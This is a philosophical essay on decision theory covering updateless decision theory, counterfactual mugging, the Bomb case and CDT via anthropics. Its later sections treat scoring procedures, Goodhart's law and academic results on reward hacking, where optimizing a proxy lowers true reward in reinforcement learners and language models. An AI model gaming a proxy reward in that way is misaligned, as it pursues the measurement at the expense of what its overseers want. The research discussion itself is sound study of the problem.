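The second agent follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. It tells an agent to do what she would have committed to doing before she made any observations. In Nesov's case, she ranks policies by

V(policy) = ½ × (payoff if heads) + ½ × (payoff if tails)

and she keeps both halves after seeing tails. Whether this makes sense for her depends on what the halves stand for.

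They may stand for uncertainty. Before the toss she wanted money but didn't know how the coin would land, so the average was her best estimate of what she would get. Now she has a better estimate. If she keeps maximizing the old one, she is pursuing a number that is no longer a good proxy for her winnings. Clifton and DiGiovanni warn about this kind of substitution, and here the substituted objective comes from the agent's own earlier self.

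On the updateless view, the probabilities of one half also represent how much she cares about each world. Her values cover all the worlds she might have been in, and seeing tails tells her which one she is in without changing what matters to her. According to LessWrong Wiki, updateless decision theory recommends paying because the decision can influence both the heads branch and the tails branch. On this view, she gives up $100 in the tails world to gain $10,000 in the heads world, and the average over the two worlds is exactly what she values rather than a proxy for it.

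Her behavior before the toss can't show which reading is right. Nesov notes that, with enough warning, she could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if she refused to pay Omega. A person who cared only about the actual world would have signed it, because she didn't yet know which world that was, and so would a person who cared about both worlds. They behave differently only after tails, when the first pays only if she has signed and the second pays either way.

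The updateless answer works for an agent who has such values. It works less well for the agent in the standard Newcomb literature, who wants money for herself and doesn't care what an imaginary counterpart would have received. If we score her by an average that includes the heads world, we give weight to something she doesn't want.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham turned the idea of acting as one would have bound oneself to act into a formula. A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. In Greene's restatement, its cohesive expected utility is

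CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)

where the sum is over possible worlds w, u(w) is the utility of a world, and ic stands for the agent's initial credences. The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and does what it prescribes for the problem in front of her. She therefore uses her observations to identify the problem, but not to score the strategies. If her initial credence in heads was one half, she pays Omega.

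An agent may not know what her initial credences were, so a second version of the formula averages over the possibilities, weighting each by her current credence that it is right. Meacham suggests we might understand initial credences as "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence.

Meacham leaves open whether the colon expresses a causal or an evidential connection. Greene argues that it has to be causal, because otherwise the theory tells people not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. But the causal version is hard to apply to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor made its guess at noon on July 1, 2017. Only a strategy adopted before then can affect the guess. The agent therefore has to judge how likely she is to be located before or after that time, using credences that include no evidence about the date. Greene thinks these probabilities are vague or impossible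 to specify.

Even if she could specify them, the theory would give odd advice. Let q be her initial credence that the prediction is still to come. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, a one-boxing strategy gains $799,000 on average if it comes before the prediction and loses $1,000 if it comes after. She should one-box only if

799,000q > 1,000(1 − q)

which means q must be above 0.125%. Suppose she spreads her credence evenly over the days of an 80-year life. She then one-boxes if the prediction came after she was about 37 days old and two-boxes if it came earlier. It is hard to see why a rational choice should depend on that.

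Greene starts a trial of acts when the agent can act, and a trial of decision procedures when she can adopt a procedure. Meacham's starting point is earlier than both and may not correspond to any time in the agent's life.

### Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives the best-known case against scoring from an earlier point of view. In this case, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She wrote in a note that she predicted you would take Right, and you can see the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice will not affect anyone else or any later prediction.

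FDT recommends Left, because if your procedure's output were Left, the simulation would also have chosen Left and the box would almost certainly have been empty. CDT and EDT both recommend Right. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should accept a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should take the act with the highest utility if you are certain which situation you are in and what each act will get you. He says a similar principle covers near-certainty, for anyone who objects that nobody should be completely certain of such things.

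Defenders of FDT reply that people who would take Left do better on average. Of a trillion trillion such people, about one burns to death and the others keep $100 that they would have spent on Right. Measured in dollars, their average is better unless staying alive is worth more than $100 trillion trillion. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) starts its defense by assuming that agent and predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. If they do, people who would take Left almost never see a bomb, although the person in MacAskill's story does see one.

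Demski answered this point in the comments on MacAskill's essay. He thinks a decision problem should always specify how agents predictably come to face it, which he calls the problem's construction. The construction gives a probability for every way things could have gone, and we should score agents by those probabilities. The description of Bomb implies that the predictor usually predicts correctly, so Demski thinks we can insist on counting the cases in which she does.

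MacAskill objects that this standard gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases. Suppose you used to think you would prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but you have now tried both and prefer hummus. Your prior favors avocado, but you should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that we should use the prior to judge policies. If you were 70% confident that you would prefer avocado, the policy of always choosing avocado had a 70% chance of getting you the sandwich you prefer, while the policy of choosing whichever you turned out to prefer had a 100% chance. Judged by your prior, the second policy is better, and it has you choose hummus now. This answers the objection because the best policy in the sandwich case prescribes the best act for someone who has tasted both. It doesn't help the person looking at the bomb, for whom the best policy and the best act differ.

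Demski's standard also raises the question of whose beliefs to use. The probabilities in a construction are those of whoever set up the problem, and the person looking at the bomb no longer shares them. MacAskill makes a related point about Yudkowsky and Soares's parent, who hopes that her daughter will follow FDT. The parent always wants the same thing for her daughter, but what kind of daughter she should hope for depends on what she knows. If she doesn't know what is in the opaque box, she should hope for a one-boxer, who will average $900,000 instead of $101,000. If she has looked inside and the daughter hasn't, she should hope for a two-boxer, who will get $1,000 more whatever the box contains.

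Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, it naturally chose Left, and the predictor must have made her rare mistake. An updateless agent can then take Right whenever she sees a bomb, because that policy doesn't affect the prediction. If the simulation saw a bomb, a person looking at one can't be sure she isn't the simulation. The commenter thought a selfish person should take Right even then, because her choice makes no difference to her if she is a simulation and saves her life if she is real. Updateless decision theory doesn't allow for this kind of selfishness, because it evaluates whole histories of the world without marking one person as "me". The commenter saw this as a problem for applying the theory to humans but not to AIs.

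### Time-slice rationality

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends time-slice rationality, which would settle these cases. On this view, what a person rationally ought to believe and do at a given time depends only on her mental states at that time, and her beliefs about her own past or future attitudes matter only in the way her beliefs about other people's attitudes do.

One reason for this view is that personal identity is puzzling. If a machine made two equally good copies of you and destroyed the original, philosophers would disagree about whether either copy was you. Hedden thinks the copies could work out what to believe without settling that question. Another reason is that people often can't tell what they used to think, and it seems odd for a rational requirement to depend on something they can't check.

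Under this view, the person Omega asks for $100 can treat her earlier self as an adviser who recommended a policy of paying without knowing how the coin would land. We usually follow advisers who know more than we do, but this one knew less. Her recommendation doesn't bind the present self, though she could have changed the present self's options by signing the contract. The present self would then pay, because refusing would cost $1,000.

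Other philosophers think earlier selves have more authority than this. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, observes that our decisions seem to have rational authority over our later conduct. They don't physically force us to act, and someone who acts on an earlier decision is still in rational control of what she does. But even if Ferrero is right, this authority doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging, because the person never made a decision about Omega, so supporters of paying have to give authority to a decision she would have made.

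Bermúdez (2010) sees a conflict of this kind in resolute choice, the theory McClennen defended. Resolute choice seems compelling from a perspective where it cannot guide action. Someone judging a whole life can see that people who stick to their plans do better, but the person who has to act is at one point in that life and knows things the plan didn't take into account.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) tries to keep the updateless recommendations without claiming that they are part of decision theory. It attributes them to a separate consideration, something like "cooperating with your past self". Someone who feels loyal to her past self can pay Omega much as she might keep a promise to a friend who has died. But if loyalty is her reason, it is one of the things she values, and the case for paying doesn't extend to people who don't feel it.

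### Which earlier position

Even if we agree to score decision procedures from an earlier point of view, we still have to choose which one. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski calls this a basic problem for updateless decision theory and asks which prior to use and how much information to leave out. He also doubts that realistic agents have a prior at all, since they may have only a series of belief states, none fully coherent. He says it is reasonable to think that updatelessness is "doomed" and to look for other ways to justify paying in counterfactual mugging, and that he has sometimes thought so himself.

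Carlsmith has similar doubts, although he would happily pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker case. He asks how far back an agent should go. If she goes back to childhood, she may be bound by a religion she has since rejected. If she goes back to before she was born, it isn't clear what she would believe about anything, including logic. Often no stage of her life will do. Someone deciding whether to pay Omega needs to go back to a time when she knew the rules of the game but not the result of the toss, but there was no such time because she learned both at once.

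The choice of position can change the answer. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin and asks for $100 because the digit is odd. Someone who can't calculate the digit might have given odd and even a probability of one half each, and from that position paying is still worth $4,950. But in standard probability theory, every mathematical truth has probability 1. If her initial credences obey that theory, as Meacham's formula seems to assume, she was always certain that the digit was odd, and she should refuse.

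A commenter on Nesov's post raised another difficulty by inventing No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. A policy of paying gains $4,950 on average if Omega turns up and forgoes $10,000 if No-mega does, so it is the better policy only if No-mega is less than about half as likely as Omega. Another reader thought No-mega could be ignored because Omega is the one who has appeared. A third objected that an updateless agent isn't supposed to update on Omega's appearance. An agent that updates on Omega's appearance but not on the coin toss needs a reason for treating the two observations differently.

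### Reaching the ex ante policy from CDT

It may be possible to recommend the ex ante policy without asking the agent to ignore what she knows. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, keep CDT but change the agent's beliefs about where she is. If the predictor works by simulating her, she can't rule out that she is the simulation. If she is, her choice causes the opaque box to be full or empty.

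Take the predictor that is right 90% of the time. We can model it as running a simulation 80% of the time and guessing at random otherwise. There is then always one real agent and, on average, 0.8 of a simulated one. Under a rule called Generalised Thirding, an agent's credence in each position is proportional to the expected number of agents in that position. She therefore has a credence of 0.8/1.8, or 4/9, that she is a simulation. For a follower of CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is

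4/9 × $1,000,000 − 5/9 × $1,000 ≈ $443,889

This is the ex ante advantage, $799,000, divided by 1.8. Dividing by the number of agents changes the size of the advantage but can't turn it into a disadvantage.

Not every rule for such beliefs works as well. Under Halfing, the agent gives each possible world its prior probability and then divides that probability among the agents in it, which here gives her a 40% credence that she is a simulation. If the opaque box can hold only $1,400, one-boxing is still better ex ante by $120. But a follower of CDT who uses Halfing calculates the expected gain from one-boxing as 0.4 × $1,400 − 0.6 × $1,000 = −$40, so she takes both boxes.

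The same idea applies to counterfactual mugging. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega simulates someone who believes it landed tails. A person who seems to see tails can then no longer be sure how the coin landed, because she is as likely to be that simulation as to be real. If she is the simulation, paying gets the real person $10,000. If she is real, it costs her $100. Under CDT, the expected value of paying is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, the same as the ex ante figure.

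Cooper and colleagues also study agents whose choices are related in more complicated ways. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, because a drug erases her memory in between, and her silence counts only if she stays silent both times. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, she expects Theodora to stay silent each time with probability

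F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea can model this as Theodora running three simulations of her each time, then doing what most of them do with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. There are six simulations in all, so Dorothea has a credence of 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea. Her utility is 3 if everyone stays silent, 5 if only she testifies, 2 if both twins testify, and 0 if she stays silent and Theodora testifies.

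| Dorothea's chance of staying silent | Average utility ex ante | Whether CDT with these beliefs permits it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 36% | 1.68 | Yes |
| About 88% | 2.19 | Yes |
| 100% | 2.08 | No |

Cooper and colleagues' method permits a policy if someone who expects to follow it sees no gain in changing one choice. It permits Dorothea's best possible policy, but also her worst, at about 36%. At 36%, being silent and testifying look equally good to her, so she has no reason to change her policy. Adjusting the beliefs used in CDT can therefore show that the ex ante policy is defensible, but it doesn't always single that policy out.

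Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and twins that don't run simulations, as long as their behavior changes smoothly with the agent's policy. If their behavior can jump, the paper proves that no reasonable set of beliefs about the agent's location will always make CDT permit the best policy. Beliefs count as reasonable here if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of her that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

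They also have to choose how to calculate the ex ante score. They condition on the agent's policy, as EDT does, because a causal score would depend on the date from which it is calculated. If the predictor works from a person's genes, she can't change the prediction by binding herself to one-box after birth, so CDT recommends two-boxing from every date in her life. To get a different answer, we would have to imagine her choosing her own genes. Cooper and colleagues therefore explain how a follower of CDT might reach a particular ex ante standard, but don't show that she should accept it.

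Their approach also assumes that a simulated agent cares about what happens to the real one. If she is selfish and expects to vanish as soon as she chooses, she has no reason to make the choice that gets the real agent's box filled.

### What would change minds

Some people who would refuse Omega might be persuaded to pay in a version of the game where neither side of the coin loses. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. People who would pay either way leave with $9,900, and people who would refuse either way leave with nothing. A follower of CDT who is sure she is real still refuses, because paying now doesn't cause her to be someone who would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. But a follower of EDT may pay without caring about the other world, since paying on heads is good evidence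 that she would have paid on tails. The example is therefore a stronger objection to CDT than to updating.

Evidence about how Omega makes its predictions could matter more. If a follower of CDT learned that Omega runs detailed simulations of people, and she cared about the real person's money as much as her own, she could pay without changing her decision theory. If she learned that Omega uses a questionnaire, she would have little reason to think she was in a simulation, so she would go back to refusing. An updateless agent would pay in both cases if the predictions were equally accurate.

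Higher stakes might sway people on the updateless side. One of Nesov's readers imagined that Omega might have explained how to build a safe artificial general intelligence on heads, and that it asks you to murder 15 people on tails. Another reader said they would commit the murders if they trusted Omega. Someone who would pay $100 but refuse to kill could say that murder is wrong whatever it achieves. But she might refuse because the 15 people are real and nobody will receive the benefit. If so, she doesn't care about both worlds as the updateless answer requires, and she needs another reason to pay the $100.

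## What must hold for a score to track terminal values

Two people who agree on what to vary, what to hold fixed and when to start counting will calculate the same score for each decision procedure. They still need to know whether a higher-scoring procedure serves the agent's terminal values better. When the score comes from a list of test problems, we can write down the further assumptions that Clifton and DiGiovanni say are needed.

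Let M(d) be the score of procedure d, and V(d) the utility the agent can expect over her life if she uses d. M ranks procedures as V does if, for any two procedures d and e, M(d) > M(e) exactly when V(d) > V(e). Both quantities have parts:

- M(d) = Σ wᵢ × mᵢ(d)
- V(d) = Σ pᵢ × vᵢ(d) + s(d)

Here wᵢ is the weight the scorer gives to problem i, and mᵢ(d) is the average payoff of d's users in it. For the agent, pᵢ is how often she expects to meet problem i, vᵢ(d) is the average utility she would get there, and s(d) is whatever else having the procedure does for her. The two rankings agree if:

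- **Payoff:** vᵢ(d) equals mᵢ(d) times a positive constant, the same in every problem, plus an amount that doesn't depend on d.
- **Mix:** the weights wᵢ are proportional to the frequencies pᵢ.
- **Side effects:** s(d) is the same for every procedure.

V is then a positive multiple of M plus a constant. A score can also rank procedures correctly by luck, if its errors cancel. Real scores meet these conditions only roughly, so it is also important that the agreement holds when people choose or build procedures because they score highly.

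### Payoffs that rise with value

The payoff has to rise when the agent's utility rises. That would be enough if the result of every choice were certain. But a score averages over uncertain results, and an average in dollars matches an average in utility only if each extra dollar adds the same amount of utility.

Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of her winnings, so that four times the money is worth twice as much to her. In the usual Newcomb's problem, one-boxers with this utility still do much better, with an average utility of 900 against about 129 for two-boxers. But if the clear box held $750,000, one-boxers would average $900,000 and a utility of 900, while two-boxers would average $850,000 and a utility of about 912. Scoring by dollars would then rank one-boxers first, even though two-boxers do better by the agent's own values.

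A curved utility function can't express some kinds of caution. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, compares saving one person for certain with spinning a 37-number roulette wheel that saves 38 people if it lands on zero. The gamble saves about 1.03 people on average. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, an agent starts from the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. If the function squares the probability, a 1/37 chance gets a weight of 1/1,369, and the gamble is worth about 0.03 of a life. This agent would rather save one person for certain, even though a score that reports average lives saved ranks the gamble higher.

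A dollar score also leaves out anything the agent values about her own conduct. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call an objective consequentialist if it assesses only outcomes, and deontological if it assesses actions directly. A dollar score is consequentialist, so $1,000 kept honestly scores the same as $1,000 kept by breaking a promise.

Leaving out some of an agent's terminal values changes the result in Parfit's hitchhiker case. With payoffs in dollars, agents who would pay the driver average $799,100 more than agents who wouldn't, and FDT beats CDT by that amount. Suppose, though, that the hitchhiker has promised to pay, and keeping her word is worth more than $1,000 to her. CDT, applied to her actual values, then also recommends paying. The driver can foresee this as easily as he can foresee that a follower of FDT will pay, so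 the two procedures tie. The gap in the dollar score came from applying CDT to values the hitchhiker doesn't have.

### Altruists and their copies

An altruist cares about results beyond her own boxes. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes hold doses of a cure for a fatal disease. The clear box holds one dose. The opaque box holds ten if a predictor with 99% accuracy expected the agent to take only that box, and none otherwise. One-boxing saves 8.8 more lives on average than two-boxing according to EDT, while two-boxing saves one more according to CDT.

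Suppose the altruist gives EDT a 1% chance of being correct and CDT 99%. If she weights each theory's verdict by her credence in it, two-boxing is better by 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 8.8, or about 0.9 lives. But the universe may contain many people who reason as she does and face similar choices. Her one-boxing is evidence that they will one-box too, which raises the stakes under EDT. Because it doesn't cause them to one-box, the stakes under CDT stay the same. If her choice shifts each of these people's chances of one-boxing by one percentage point, 1,025 of them are enough to cancel the advantage of two-boxing. MacAskill and colleagues think the actual number of such people is far larger, and conclude that an altruist who is unsure between the theories should generally act as EDT recommends.

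The argument depends on hedging between decision theories. Proponents of hedging imagine a book from the distant future that proves which theory is correct and costs $5. Not buying it seems reckless when lives are at stake, yet under both EDT and CDT the $5 is wasted, because each theory already recommends an act. The proponents also acknowledge that hedging faces a regress, since an agent who weighs theories against each other needs a second theory for doing so, and she may be unsure about that one too.

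Even for an altruist who is certain of EDT, her own results can be a poor guide. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, the clear box holds $10,000 for an effective charity and the opaque box may hold $20,000. The agent has an evil twin who always chooses as she does, plays for half the money, and gives the winnings to an organization that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. One-boxing earns her charity $9,600 more on average than two-boxing, but the twin cancels $4,800 of that. With three such twins, one-boxing would leave the world $4,800 worse off than two-boxing, although a score that counted only her own donations would still rank it first. MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare, because someone whose choices match one other person's probably matches a great many people's, and most of them won't be evil twins.

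Wilkinson uses the same copies to argue that an altruist who accepts EDT can't be risk-averse in practice. If thousands of people like her face the roulette wheel, her choice is evidence about thousands of separate spins, and the total will probably be close to its expected value. With 1,000 spins, an altruist whose utility is the square root of lives saved slightly prefers the gamble. Buchak's agent, who squares probabilities, needs about 17,000 spins to prefer it. A plain average of lives saved is a good metric for an altruist who accepts EDT and believes she has many copies, but it may be a bad one for an equally cautious altruist who accepts CDT, because she considers only the spin she causes.

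### The mix of problems

Even if money is all the agent wants, a score can mislead her by testing procedures on problems she will rarely meet. In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT average $799,000 more than followers of CDT. In XOR blackmail, counted over everyone who hears the termite rumor, they lose $990 more. If a fraction f of the agent's problems are Newcomb problems and the rest are termite rumors, EDT's advantage per problem is

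799,000 × f − 990 × (1 − f)

This is zero when f is 990/799,990, or about 1 in 800.

| Share of Newcomb problems | EDT's average advantage over CDT |
|---|---|
| 50% | $399,005 |
| 1% | $7,010 |
| 0.1% | −$190 |
| None | −$990 |

If a textbook gives each puzzle one page, a scorer who weights every page equally will rate EDT far above CDT. An agent who expects one Newcomb problem for every thousand rumors would do better with CDT. An agent who can say only that Newcomb problems make up between 0.05% and 1% of cases can't rank the two.

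The break-even point also depends on the stakes. If the blackmailer asked for $100,000 instead of $1,000, EDT agents would still pay, and CDT agents would do better whenever Newcomb problems made up less than about 11% of the total. The letter in Soares and Fallenstein's stock-trading example costs the agent an average of $99.6 million more if it follows EDT, and the agent would need about 125 Newcomb problems to earn that back.

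FDT one-boxes and refuses to pay, so it does at least as well as either rival in both problems and ranks first on this list however often each problem occurs. A procedure that won every fair problem would be attractive for the same reason, since its supporters wouldn't have to estimate any frequencies.

The mix of problems an agent meets can also depend on her procedure. Suppose a predictor lets every two-boxer play but admits only one in ten one-boxers. The one-boxers who play average $900,000, but one-boxers as a group average $90,000, less than the two-boxers' $101,000. A score that starts when the boxes appear leaves out the one-boxers who were turned away. To compare the procedures, the agent needs to know how often she would meet each problem under each procedure.

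### Effects outside the scored choices

A decision procedure can affect someone's life in ways unrelated to the choices on the test, for example by taking time to use. Suppose an elaborate procedure gains $799,000 in Newcomb's problem but takes an extra dollar's worth of thought on every decision. If one decision in a million is a Newcomb problem, the procedure gains about 80 cents per decision on average and costs a dollar, so its user loses about 20 cents per decision even though it does better on the test.

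People may also care about how they decide. Someone might want to visit a sick friend without first calculating whether the visit is worthwhile. A procedure that made her calculate would take away something she values, even if she still went every time.

Restricting the test to fair problems doesn't help here, and may make things worse. Suppose an insurer gives a $50 discount to anyone with a certificate in EDT. A fair test leaves out the discount because the discount rewards people for their theory rather than their choices. That is sensible if the aim is to find out who decides well, but an agent picking a procedure for her own benefit should count the $50. So a score that measures decision-making skill well can still be a poor guide to what an agent would gain by adopting a procedure.

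### Choosing procedures for their scores

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when people use it as a target. Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, reports that the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have noticed the problem first, and credits Keith Hoskin with the version most people now repeat.

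Manheim's examples show two ways a score can fail to track what it stands for. Height and skill at basketball go together, but the tallest people are probably not the best players, because the relation is weaker at the extreme even when nobody cheats. In the second example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts giving marks for questions. Students then ask questions for the marks, including some that get in the way of learning. Ranking existing decision procedures by score risks the first problem, and designing procedures to score well risks both.

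How much harm selection does depends on the errors in the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the measure as the goal plus an error and describe four results of selecting ever higher scores:

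- **None:** the score stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum.
- **Benign:** the correlation between score and goal fades to zero among the high scorers, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
- **Weak:** the goal stops short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** the goal falls to its minimum.

If the goal and the error follow independent bell curves, and the goal has three times the variance of the error, a procedure that scores 100 points above average is about 75 points better on the goal, which is the benign case. The strong case can arise when huge errors are more common than under a bell curve. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors also tend to occur where the goal is low. The goal averages 1 across the whole population, but with one choice of settings it averages only about 1/10,000 among those who score above 100. Tests of decision procedures could have errors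 of this kind if a few problems with enormous prizes dominate the average.

### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is completely safe to pursue a proxy. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy that earns a high total of a numerical reward. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of policy π and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

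J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward. The two rewards don't have to match exactly, because two policies can score the same on one and differently on the other.

For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the one room it leaves out is never worth more than a room it counts.

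This holds only if the robot's policy settles for certain which rooms it cleans. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the bedroom with 90% probability scores only 0.9 on average but is worth 1.9.

The main theorem extends this to any set of policies that includes some policy together with all the small adjustments to its probabilities. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank every policy identically, unless one of them gives all policies the same value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so every reward function has a direction in which it increases fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. The theorem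 still applies if we consider only near-optimal policies, because small adjustments are still possible there.

Unhackability is easier to achieve with a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite set with at least two distinct policies allows a useful proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by excluding policies whose action frequencies all lie on one line.

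The theorem doesn't apply directly to Newcomb's problem, because it assumes an environment that responds to actions, and Newcomb's predictor responds to the policy itself. The contrast between finite and continuous sets is still useful, though. To compare CDT, EDT and FDT, a score only has to rank three pairs correctly, and even a fairly crude one might do that. But someone who continuously adjusts a procedure to raise its score has many more chances to find a pair that the score ranks wrongly.

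Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict, because a proxy counts as hackable even if it misranks only policies that nobody would find. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a looser standard. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary way of behaving, and call it hacking if optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than that behavior did. For example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys while people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that an agent can improve the true reward by pursuing the proxy with a penalty for straying from the original behavior, and that a stronger correlation permits a smaller penalty. By analogy, a score that works for familiar decision procedures deserves more trust when applied to slight variations on them than to very different new ones.

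Later work also examines what happens as optimization pressure increases. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments in small simulated worlds. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once as selection on a proxy gets stronger. Marklund and colleagues study fixed objectives that assess only outcomes. They prove that, under their conditions, a very capable agent does much worse than one that acts at random, while an agent with suitably limited abilities produces valuable results.

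### Whether calling the payoffs utilities solves the problem

Defenders of the results view can answer the examples about caution, promises and altruism by saying that the payoffs stand for utilities by definition, as Yudkowsky and Soares's dollars do.

The reply deals with most failures of the payoff condition. The square-root agent's table should list 900 and 912, the hitchhiker's should include the value of keeping her word, and the altruist's should cover everyone her choice affects. The reply also doesn't favor either main theory, since EDT and CDT differ only in the probabilities they use. MacAskill and colleagues support this with a theorem of Joyce's, which they use to construct a value function that both theories can share.

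Buchak's cautious agent is an exception because she doesn't rank gambles by their expected utility, and in general no choice of utilities will make her rankings look as if she does. Calling the payoffs utilities therefore makes the score track terminal values only for agents who accept that they should maximize expected utility.

The reply also makes the results harder to apply to other agents. A table that gives FDT a large advantage in the hitchhiker case describes an agent who doesn't mind breaking her word, so a reader who does mind can't assume that FDT would have the same advantage for her.

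A scorer can't learn from utilities how often each problem occurs. Suppose a designer tests procedures on equal numbers of Newcomb problems and termite rumors, but only one in a thousand of the problems the agent will meet is a Newcomb problem and the rest are rumors. A small change to a procedure gains 500 units of utility in each Newcomb problem and loses 1 unit in each rumor. Although every payoff in the test is correct, the change gains an average of about 250 units per problem in the test but loses the agent about half a unit per problem in practice.

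*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for reinforcement learning when the reward is correct but the agent's model of its environment is wrong. If the agent can make small adjustments to its policy, any model that ranks some policies above others, but doesn't match the true ranking exactly, will reverse the true order of some pair. The paper also limits the size of these mistakes. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the model's probabilities are wrong by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the agent effectively plans 10 steps ahead, a policy that the model rates as better by more than about 0.1 can't actually be worse by more than about 0.1, out of a possible total of 10. If it plans 100 steps ahead, the limit rises to about 10 out of 100. A small error in the model can therefore matter much more when ranking procedures over a lifetime than over a single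 choice.

Side effects are also a problem, unless the utilities describe the agent's whole life instead of just her results in the test. Outside thought experiments, nobody can stipulate that the payoffs are right. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that maximizing a proxy utility function can do harm, and suggests that this is a problem for applying decision theory.

Choosing the procedure with the highest estimated utility can mislead a scorer even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose 100 procedures are equally good for the agent, and each estimate has a random error, typically about 10 units. The procedure with the highest estimate will look about 25 units better than it is, and the agent will gain nothing by choosing it over the others.

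## What scores on artificial agents show

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* observes that many decision theorists have strong opinions about which theory is best for Newcomb's problem but never specify a performance metric. Researchers who train or test artificial agents have to specify one, because a learning algorithm needs a number to increase and a questionnaire needs a scoring key.

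### Learners that score their acts

In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied how ordinary reinforcement learners behave when the environment responds to their policy, the probability with which they take each act in each situation (*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*). In one example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Careful days have fewer accidents and only slightly longer trips, so careful driving looks better. But other drivers don't know during the experiment which kind of day it is. If cars of this type then always drive carefully, other drivers may learn this and cut in front of them, and the experiment's results would no longer apply.

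The learners in the paper are value-based. They estimate how much reward each act brings, usually take the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others. Let q(a | π) be the average reward from act a when the learner's policy is π. A policy is ratifiable if it takes only acts that do best given that policy:

π(a) > 0 only if q(a | π) ≥ q(b | π) for every act b

Suppose a learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually takes only the acts it rates highest. Bell and colleagues prove that if its policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. If some other act did better under that policy, the learner would discover this by experimenting and would switch.

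In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy but not which act it will take on a given day. Using the standard figures, suppose the opaque box is full with probability 0.1 + 0.8p when a learner one-boxes with probability p. The predictor is then right 90% of the time about a learner that always makes the same choice.

| Chance of one-boxing | Average when it one-boxes | Average when it two-boxes | Average for the policy |
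|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0% | $100,000 | $101,000 | $101,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in every row, so the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, which has the lowest average. When a learner that starts by one-boxing tries two-boxing, the box is usually still full. The learner then two-boxes more often, the predictor fills the box less often, and the learner ends up with $101,000 a game. Chloe proposed much the same standard in Gallow's dialogue when she called a choice irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the same long run.

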